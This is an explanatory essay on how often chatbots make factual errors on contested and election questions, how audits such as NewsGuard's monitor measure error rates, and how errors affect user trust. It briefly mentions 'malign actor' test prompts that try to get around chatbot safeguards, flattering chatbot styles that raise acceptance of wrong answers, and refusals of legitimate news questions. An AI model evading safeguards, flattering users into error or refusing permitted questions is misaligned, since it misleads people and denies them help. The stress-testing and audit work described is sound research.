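# How often language models are wrong on contested questions, and what their errors do to trust

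## Contested questions, factual errors and trust

A large language model is a program that writes text based on statistical patterns in a very large collection of existing text. Companies offer these models to the public mostly as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. People ask chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets, and also about elections, wars and vaccines. In a 2025 Reuters survey of 48 countries, 7% of respondents and 15% of those under 25 used AI assistants for news every week, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

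Some questions people ask chatbots are contested, meaning that a substantial part of the public or of the experts disagrees about the answer. A user who gets a wrong answer to such a question may believe it, or may notice the error and then doubt the chatbot's correct answers too.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model first learns the patterns of language and many facts from a collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often to reduce false statements. Its knowledge does not update after that, so an answer based on training alone cannot include last week's news. Many chatbots therefore add retrieval, in which the software searches the web or another set of documents and the model bases its answer on the results.

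Retrieval supplies newer facts and links that a reader can open, but it also introduces new kinds of error. When a BBC journalist asked Copilot in 2025 whether to worry about bird flu, the answer included a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford". The EBU reports that the source was a BBC article from 2006.

A chatbot's false statements are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers define the term differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. They also note another common definition, which counts any output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt as a hallucination.

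The difference matters for contested questions because false claims about vaccines and elections are common on the web. A model that repeats one is wrong even though its answer is grounded in its training data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer may reproduce a familiar human misconception rather than be a random guess. The paper also cites a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the model's source text or instructions. The Oxford answer may have been faithful to its 2006 article.

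"Factual error" is the safer term for a statement in an answer that the best available evidence shows to be false, or that presents an unsettled matter as settled.

### Four kinds of contested question

What counts as an error depends on why people disagree. Sometimes the disagreement exists only among the public. Large epidemiological studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, yet many people believe there is one. An answer that affirms the link is an error, and so is one that describes the research as evenly divided.

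On other questions the evidence is unsettled. Economists disagree about whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment, and they have published careful estimates on both sides. Neither answer contradicts a known fact, so a chatbot can report either finding or say which looks stronger, but it is wrong to present the dispute as settled. One BBC evaluator in the EBU study complained that Gemini did this, giving an explanation where a good journalist would have written "we don't know".

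While a war continues, nobody yet knows the true number of casualties, and the parties doing the counting often have an interest in the total. A sound answer gives a figure with its date and source. An answer is wrong if it presents an old count as current, one army's claim as established fact, or a forecast as a count. The EBU's journalists found a forecast presented as a count in an answer about the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. Soon after the quake, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. About two months later, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave that range and said the figures lacked official confirmation, which implied that they came from a count.

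Disputes about abortion law are about values, but they also involve facts. Evidence can't make "the law should permit abortion" a factual error, and the same is true of the opposite view. But an answer can be wrong about a country's time limit or what a court ruled. In a similar case from the EBU study, Perplexity answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) makes much the same distinction. The company wants its model to offer several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and to be factually accurate on every topic.

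A chatbot that declares abortion right or wrong presents an opinion as a fact. This is a failing but not a factual error, because the "unsettled matter" in the definition of factual error has to be something that evidence could settle, at least in principle. Many questions involve both facts and judgement. For example, the EBU asked every chatbot it tested, "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The answer depends on facts about Hungarian courts and media law, and also on a judgement about what "dictator" means.

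### Factual errors and other failings

For the EBU study, journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy. Quoting the 45% as the share of false answers would therefore overstate that share more than twofold.

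An answer can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Asked about the salvage of the yacht Bayesian, Copilot left out an accident that had killed a diver almost a month earlier and badly delayed the work. An omission can also make a statement false. ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analysed extreme weather events in 2024". The source had recorded 219 events, had enough data to study 29, and found an effect in 25 of those, so the answer implied a share of 11% instead of 86%. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of such failures, classifies the answer as an omission, though the word "analysed" also makes it false. Developers may hold their models to a wider standard than factual accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, counts selective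 emphasis and technically true statements as deception when they are meant to create a false impression.

False balance is a kind of missing context in which an answer presents two positions without indicating how well supported each one is. It is a factual error when the answer states or plainly implies that a settled question is open. Presenting both sides of a dispute about values is not a factual error.

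Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Its test sends a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compares the replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other scores low even if every sentence is true, so the scores don't measure how often a model is wrong. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

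Abstention, when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know, is not an error. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that only ever said "I don't know" would never err. Such a model would be of little use, however, and the EBU toolkit counts refusing legitimate news questions as a failure, though the journalists met only 17 refusals in 3,113 questions. A model abstains if it says "I don't know whether vaccines cause autism", but it makes a false claim about the evidence if it says "nobody knows whether vaccines cause autism". Anthropic's constitution treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. This vagueness differs from abstention because it leaves the user unable to tell whether the question has an answer.

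### Hard cases

Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the quote to President Zelensky, although the page it cited correctly named Svyrydenko. This is a factual error because the answer misstates who spoke. If the answer had named Svyrydenko but linked to an unrelated page, every statement in it would have been true and only the sourcing would have been wrong.

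An answer should be judged against the evidence on the day it is given. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Pope Francis as the current pope. He had died on 21 April, and Copilot included the date of his death in the same answer. All three would have been right in mid-April, which explains the error but does not excuse it. A claim that includes a date can stay true after the facts change. "NATO had 30 members at the start of 2023" is still correct, but Copilot was wrong to say in 2025 that NATO had 30 members, because by then it had 32.

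The rule also keeps correct answers from being counted as errors when they later go out of date. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked participants which country has the most forest per inhabitant. Suriname was the correct answer while the experiment ran, but by 29 November Guyana ranked first in the sources. Regrading the old answers against the new ranking would wrongly mark "Suriname" as an error.

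A false-premise question assumes something untrue. Yazan and colleagues used one about which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025, taken from a public collection of chatbot queries. No firm had, so "BlackRock", the wrong answer in their experiment, is false. An answer can also confirm a false premise when each of its sentences is true. Suppose a user asks why vaccines cause autism and gets an accurate account of what worried parents believe, with no word on whether they are right. Explaining why something happens implies that it does, so the answer confirms the user's false belief and also counts as a factual error.

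Anthropic's constitution gives an example of the limit to this. Explaining what a tarot card means is not a claim that tarot predicts anything, because everyone can see that the explanation is given within the framework of tarot. The vaccine question was about the world, with no such framework.

Chatbots can also overcorrect by denying a true premise, which is as much an error as accepting a false one. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned on a trip planned for eight days.

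### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's expectation that the model's next answer will be right. Reliance is accepting an answer or acting on it, regardless of how much the user says they trust the model. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable behaviour. They argue that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI when they should.

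Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting its right answers or rechecking them needlessly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists distrust after past errors as one possible cause of underreliance.

People can distrust chatbots and still rely on them completely. For example, a voter who thinks chatbots are unreliable might ask one for the address of her polling station twenty minutes before the polls close, then drive to the address it gives.

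Reliance can also change for reasons that have little to do with trust. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" With participants' general trust in chatbots held constant, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high for the warm version. The direction of the effect is clear, but the estimate is imprecise and the researchers measured trust only after the task.

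Trust and reliance mostly move together. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), overreliance rose with users' last reported trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and underreliance fell (−0.90 to −0.74). The researchers grouped the interactions by trust level before calculating these correlations, which tends to raise them, so they probably overstate how well one person's trust predicts that person's next decision.

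In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the chatbot were correct more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Users would therefore do best to trust some answers more than others, and a model can help with this if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model marks a hundred answers "80% sure", about eighty of them are right. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) explains that automation researchers also call users' trust calibrated when how well they think a system performs matches how well it does perform. A calibrated model does not guarantee calibrated trust, since users may ignore the percentages.

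### The argument from error to distrust

Kalai and colleagues write in their abstract that hallucinations "undermine trust", but their paper is mainly about the statistics of why models err. The longer argument behind this seemingly obvious remark is that errors make people distrust the models, and people who distrust them will not use them for high-stakes work, where someone could lose their health, money or liberty because of a wrong answer, even on questions the models answer well.

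Some survey evidence sits awkwardly with this. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, in the same year that journalists found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of chatbot answers. If users do not notice the errors, the danger is overreliance, and the argument stops at its second step. Spelled out, it has four premises:

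1. Language models often make factual errors on contested questions.
2. Users notice these errors.
3. Noticed errors lower users' trust in the correct answers too.
4. Lowered trust keeps the models out of high-stakes work.

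## What an error rate measures

The first premise of the argument, that language models often make factual errors on contested questions, needs an error rate to support it. Tests published in 2025 alone reported that between 5% and 57% of answers were false. Some of that gap reflects real differences between chatbots, but much of it comes from decisions the testers made beforehand: what to ask and how to word it, whether a refusal counts, how much of an answer must be wrong for the whole answer to be marked wrong, and who judges the answers.

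### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites for reliability, has tested the leading chatbots since July 2024, monthly at first and quarterly in 2026. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, the company's analysts pick ten provably false claims spreading online for each edition, on politics, health, international affairs or companies, and write three prompts about each. The first asks about the claim neutrally. The second is a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. The third is written as if by a "malign actor" who wants the chatbot to produce misinformation, and it sometimes includes instructions for getting around the model's safeguards.

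That makes 30 prompts per chatbot, so an edition yields 300 answers from ten chatbots or 330 from eleven. The analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and adds only a caveat counts as misinformation.

In June 2025, social media users circulated a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 as proof that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. The site's flight history showed no landing in Iran, and the airline denied the claim. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the flight six days after the story first appeared, and six repeated the claim as fact.

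NewsGuard's headline figure is the share of all answers that its analysts mark as misinformation. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rise from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a figure of "more than 28%". *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covers the same 11 chatbots, but its public summary gives no rate.

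The results for the months between the two Augusts are less consistent than the headline trend. The table covers ten editions. Its last column, which is not NewsGuard's, shows false answers as a share of the prompts the chatbots answered.

| NewsGuard edition | False claim repeated | No response | False, as a share of prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 26% |
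| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 31% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

Two other editions don't fit the table. In January 2025 NewsGuard tested the chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, they repeated the false claim or failed to respond more than half the time. In May 2025 NewsGuard took all its claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, and gave only a combined figure of 24% for false claims and non-responses.

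### Refusals and the doubling

In August 2024 the chatbots declined 31% of the prompts and repeated the false claim in 18%, which is 26% of the prompts they answered. A year later they answered every prompt and repeated the false claim in 35%. The rate among answered prompts therefore rose by about a third.

NewsGuard also reports a "fail rate", which counts non-responses as well as false claims. This rate fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. NewsGuard (2025), the company's press release, has the subheading "average fail rate doubles", and the company explains further down that the broader fail rate had been higher the year before.

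All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rise from 18% to 35% matters to someone worried about how much false information chatbots spread. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often chatbots are wrong when they do answer, so the 26% and the 35% matter for trust.

Even that comparison is imperfect, because the chatbots of 2024 probably did not refuse at random. If they declined the prompts they were most likely to get wrong, their 26% false rate on the prompts they answered is lower than it would have been had they answered everything. That rate would have been between 18%, if every refusal had become a debunk, and 49%, if every refusal had become a false claim. The 35% rate in 2025 falls about midway between the two. The share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%, so in net terms 14 points of debunks and 17 points of false claims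 replaced the 31 points of refusals. These totals don't show whether chatbots got worse at recognising falsehoods or simply stopped declining to answer.

The trend also depends on the starting month. August 2024 had the lowest rate in the series, tied with at least one other month. From the first edition, a month earlier, the headline rate rose only from 30% to 35%, and the rate among answered prompts fell from 42% to 35%.

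Each edition also uses new claims, so a chatbot's scores from different months are not directly comparable. NewsGuard acknowledges this in places. It attributed September 2024's improvement largely to several claims being unusually high-profile and widely debunked online. For July 2025, when the rate was 20%, it suggested that there had been fewer fast-moving news events to produce new falsehoods. The rate then rose 15 points in a single month, almost as much as the year-long increase that made headlines.

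Refusals complicate comparisons between chatbots too. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes an earlier test in which only ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries. It was completely wrong on 57% of them, against 37% for Perplexity, the lowest failure rate in the group. Without knowing how many queries each tool declined, a reader can't tell how much of that difference comes from accuracy and how much from refusals.

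### Thirty prompts per chatbot

For its first year, NewsGuard published averages and withheld most of the chatbots' individual scores. In September 2025 it published the August scores by name, saying that its company-specific data had become "robust enough to draw conclusions". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported scores of 10% for Claude, 16.67% for Gemini, 36.67% for Copilot and Mistral, 40% for ChatGPT and Meta AI, 46.67% for Perplexity and 56.67% for Inflection's Pi. Each score is a multiple of one thirtieth, which is consistent with a single monthly test of 30 prompts. The published ranking rests on those 30 prompts per chatbot, although a year of monthly tests would have given around 360.

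Claude's 10% is three false answers out of 30, and Gemini's 16.67% is five. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 26% for Claude's true error rate, meaning the rate it would show over an endless supply of similar prompts. Gemini's interval is about 7% to 34%. The two intervals largely overlap, so the test is not good evidence for ranking Claude above Gemini. Two chatbots with the same true rate of 13% would differ by at least two errors in more than half of such tests.

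Larger gaps are harder to explain by chance. Pi's 17 errors give an interval of about 39% to 73%, well above the other two. Changes over time call for the same caution. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year, a difference of only three answers. Perplexity went from no false answers to 14, an increase far too large to attribute to luck with individual prompts, though the new set of claims may have contributed.

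These intervals are also too narrow. The formula treats the 30 prompts as separate trials, but they are ten claims, each phrased three ways, and a chatbot that repeats a false claim under one phrasing is likely to repeat it under the others. If the three phrasings always produced the same result, the test would have only ten trials, and a score of 10% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%.

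The averages have the same weakness, because the chatbots tend to repeat the same false claims. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". He had not, but six of them repeated the claim. If six chatbots repeat a false claim in all three phrasings, they give 18 false answers out of a total of 300, which adds six percentage points to the average. Three more claims like that in one edition than in another would produce the whole difference between 18% and 35%.

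A single round of testing also misses how much a chatbot's answers vary. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks in which staff asked leading models the same questions every day. They found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Daily repetition is a good way to find such lapses, but it doesn't widen the range of topics tested, and Full Fact's first report covers 22 questions.

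### How much has to be wrong

Suppose each of a chatbot's answers contains ten factual claims, each claim is 97% likely to be right, and the errors occur independently. The probability that all ten claims are right is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so about 26% of the answers contain at least one error. A tester who counts claims would report an error rate of 3%, and one who counts answers would report 26%. If each answer contained twenty claims, the error rate per answer would rise to about 46%, while the rate per claim would still be 3%.

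Errors within an answer are not independent. When a chatbot relies on one bad article, several claims in its answer are likely to be wrong together, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. If each answer has ten claims and 3% of all claims are wrong, the share of answers with at least one error could be as low as 3%, if every claim in those answers is wrong, or as high as 30%, if no answer has more than one error. Converting a per-claim error rate into a per-answer rate therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

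Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had no support in the sources cited, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). If claims were independent, a summary of five would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, however. Only a small fraction of these were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations.

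NewsGuard avoids the problem of length by grading an answer only on whether it repeats the false claim. NPR, the US public radio network, also avoided it in a July 2026 test with NewsGuard. Its reporters checked the gist and central factual statements of each answer rather than every sentence. This makes long and short answers comparable, but a chatbot can pass while getting something else wrong. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. That answer counts as a debunk under NewsGuard's standard but as an error under the definition of factual error used here.

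Testers also have to decide how to score answers that are half right. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR gave full credit only if an answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. It labelled answers that did only some of this "muddled" and counted them as failures. A more lenient tester could have credited Meta AI for the caveat and published a lower error rate from the same answers.

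### The wording of the question

The monitor gives equal weight to neutral, leading and malign prompts, so its score can differ from the error rate that users encounter. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10% of its answers to neutral prompts, 30% to leading ones and 65% to malign ones. Its score is the average, 35%. If 90% of the real users who ask about such claims ask neutrally, 9% ask leading questions and 1% are trying to produce propaganda, they would get a false answer about 12% of the time.

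The malign prompts also measure a different kind of harm. Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a fake news story knows that the story is fake. Other people may be deceived by it, but the user has no reason to lose trust in the chatbot, which did as asked. Only the neutral and leading prompts matter for an argument about errors that users notice and resent, and the headline rate does not separate them from the rest.

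NPR's reporters and NewsGuard's researchers tested six chatbots without malign prompts, asking a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter is not far below NewsGuard's figure for January, but the comparison can't show whether malign prompts make much difference, since NPR tested fewer chatbots, six months later, on state propaganda only, and counted muddled answers as failures. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news, did find "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

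The answer format also affects the error rate. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, and with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The model also can't add a false detail that nobody asked for. Chatbot users normally ask open questions, which don't limit errors in these ways.

### Who marks the answers

NewsGuard, the EBU and Full Fact all had people, mostly journalists and fact checkers, mark the answers. They are well placed to spot an outdated story or a misattributed quote, and they can use a fact check to judge a false claim in circulation. NPR's reporters used fact checks supplied by NewsGuard, so their results do not independently test NewsGuard's judgement of what is false. Journalists also make mistakes. The Telegraph and News.com.au, an Australian site that NewsGuard scores 100 out of 100 for reliability, both ran the story of the Chinese cargo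 plane.

On a question like the minimum wage, an economist can tell a respectable minority view from a mistake more reliably than a general reporter can. But experts are expensive, and when they disagree about the right answer, they will also disagree about how to grade a model's answer.

A language model can mark thousands of answers quickly and cheaply, and Anthropic used one to score its test of even-handedness. But the grader may accept the same falsehood as the model it is grading. Talbot and Olson report that the automated accounts of Perplexity and Grok on X, which people often use for fact-checking, both confirmed the cargo plane story. Grading is easier with a reliable fact check, since the grader only has to compare the answer with it, but for news that is a few hours old, somebody has to write that fact check first.

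Grading mistakes matter most when a chatbot's errors are rare. Suppose a grader, human or machine, correctly marks 95% of true answers and 95% of false ones. If 35% of a chatbot's answers are false, the grader will report about 37%, which is close enough. If only 3% are false, the grader will report about 8%, and most of the answers marked false will be true. As chatbots improve, grading mistakes will account for a growing share of the published error rate.

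NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. On the monitor's own page, it advertises bespoke testing for AI companies and licenses to its database of false claims. It also promotes its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, by describing the leading models as "highly unreliable" and citing false claims "on average 35% of the time". That was the average across chatbots in August 2025, while the average across the ten editions in the table is 27%. None of this shows that the analysts mark unfairly, and their categories are clear enough for outsiders to apply. But it is a reason to give more weight to editions with full counts and worked examples, such as the one for June 2025.

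### From selected falsehoods to ordinary use

Critics have complained that the leading and malign prompts are meant to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that this is "a feature, not a bug". The company says its analysts have seen people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs and to help produce propaganda. It adds that people are most likely to turn to AI, and bad actors are most active, during breaking news, elections and wars. By NewsGuard's count, the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims.

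This is a persuasive case for a stress test. A developer who wants to know how a model behaves when the web is full of lies about a war learns little from asking it easy factual questions. NewsGuard also has a good reason to test claims in the month they spread. Once fact checks appear, chatbots find and cite them, so models usually do better in later tests. In its own trial, Full Fact asked several models neutral questions just before publishing its fact checks and again afterwards, and several models corrected themselves the second time. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, so its better result could come from the newer product or from the later date.

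The error rate in ordinary use depends partly on how often users ask about circulating falsehoods, which a stress test does not measure. If one question in fifty concerned such a claim and chatbots got 35% of those wrong, as the monitor found, those errors would affect 0.7% of all answers. If it were one in five, they would affect 7%. Google made a similar point about NPR's test, calling the queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

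The error rate depends on which falsehoods a tester chooses, even within a single topic. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small peer-reviewed study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested chatbots on Kremlin disinformation. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* compares its result with one of NewsGuard's. The study's prompts produced false claims 5% of the time, while NewsGuard's had done so 33% of the time. References to Pravda sites were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. A tester who picks obscure claims will therefore tend to find more problems than one who picks famous ones, even if both test honestly.

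The error rate on ordinary questions, though, may be as high as NewsGuard's figure or higher. Journalists in the EBU study asked ordinary news questions and found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers. Full Fact asked 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. No model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive topics, but some presented outdated figures as current or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. NewsGuard's score would not include errors like these, because it covers only the false claim under test.

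A count of errors is even harder to use without the total number of questions. Full Fact's trial recorded 39 major errors in five months. Its published list includes an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window that several models called real, and a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia that Grok placed in Tel Aviv. The list is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate without knowing how many questions were asked.

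Even a sound error rate means little without a comparison. NPR's reporters also ran their 30 questions through four ordinary search engines, and counted a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Even so, the search engines failed to challenge the falsehoods more often than the chatbots did, so a user who switched from chatbots to a page of links would probably have done worse on those questions. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the search engines.

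## Measured error rates on elections and news

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted at least seven groups to publish audits of chatbots that year. The share of answers in which they found a factual error ranged from zero to 36%. The groups asked about quite different things, from registration deadlines to whether voting machines are rigged.

At a meeting of researchers at Georgetown University days before the vote, Jonathan Nagler of New York University presented two collections of real queries, one from Grok and one of donated ChatGPT conversations (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for.

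Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Schaul and Duncan's Washington Post investigation, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), cites another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The second question apparently covered any AI tool and any election, so it may include people who had only read an AI summary above their search results.

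### Voting rules

The most detailed account of errors on practical questions is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research group. In June 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots 15 voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They had consulted current and former election officials about the questions, and they wrote a full correct answer to each one from official sources. An AI model compared the chatbots' answers with these and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then graded the chatbots' answers.

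In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those had the central point right but left out something a voter could need, such as the option of casting a provisional ballot without ID. An omission like that can keep someone from voting. But only 12% of all the English answers were false or out of date, and that is the figure to compare with other error rates.

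Many of the wrong answers repeated outdated rules. In 2026, Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot could not be verified had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem. Five of the six chatbots gave the previous deadline of five business days. For a Tuesday election, their answer put the deadline on the following Tuesday instead of Sunday. Every chatbot said in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could disqualify a Pennsylvania mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

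The breadth of the question also affected the answers. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four identifying digits, but a ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about voting by mail produced 36 answers, and only four explained it. An auditor who asks only narrow questions will therefore miss some of the omissions in answers to voters' general questions.

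ISD chose its ten states partly because they had recently changed their rules or were in litigation over them, so the rate for the whole country is probably lower. Among the ten, the share of false or outdated answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio.

A larger audit produced a similar figure. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises research for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) on seven AI products and 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

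Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers about voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven audited products gave about the same number of answers, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features) must have averaged about 7%. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting on the audit, Claude listed registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

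Kevin Greene of Princeton University found higher accuracy in models' answers about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Bode and Groome report that most of the answers he checked were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though some models refused to answer. The error rate was therefore 5% to 8%, or lower if some of the remaining answers were only incomplete.

When incomplete answers are set aside, the error rate on voting rules in the three audits was between about 5% and 14%, so the findings of "29% flawed" and "95% accurate" are closer than they sound.

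All three also found that the models served Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. In ISD's test, 18% of answers in Spanish were false or outdated, against 12% in English, and 55% were both accurate and complete, against 71% in English. "Can I vote by mail?" got a fully correct answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. IFPG found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% of the same questions in English. Greene found accuracy lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so using a language other than English does not by itself explain the gap.

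A registration deadline is not a contested question, because hardly anyone disputes the date, even where people disagree bitterly about what it should be. These figures are most useful as a baseline for how often chatbots get plain facts wrong on a politically charged subject.

### Candidates and districts

Questions about who is on the ballot have plain answers too, but chatbots did worse on them. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. Every voter had a House race in 2026, so every guide should have named a congressional district, but 48% named none. Of the guides that named one, 22% named the wrong one and so told voters to consider candidates they could not vote for.

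Together, these figures mean about 11% of all the guides put the voter in the wrong district. The 22% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a guide that names a district. As with NewsGuard's refusals, the ranking of products depends on which figure one uses. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but only because they usually gave no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

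Some guides included races that did not exist. ChatGPT listed a US Senate election in Missouri, which had none that year. After the words "Here's what I can confirm", Claude listed two Wyoming politicians as the Senate candidates, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. Amazon paused Alexa's ability to write voter guides after the Post contacted it.

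Omissions are a bigger problem for lists of candidates than for voting rules. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In the second round, the researchers found no false statements, but 89% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one declared candidate. Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and others were still filing, accounted for much of the problem. States United counts such lists as accurate but incomplete. That is generous, because a reader who gets a list without a warning will assume it includes everyone running. Under the definition of factual error used here, a list that implies it is complete when it isn't would be an error.

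Chatbots have also invented facts about candidates. *Electoral Hallucinations*, a report by the British think tank Demos, describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*, 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors. The services made up a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal, and gave the wrong date for the election. Robinson's *A Scottish Post* adds that one answer said Scottish National Party figures were still under investigation for fraud after they had been cleared.

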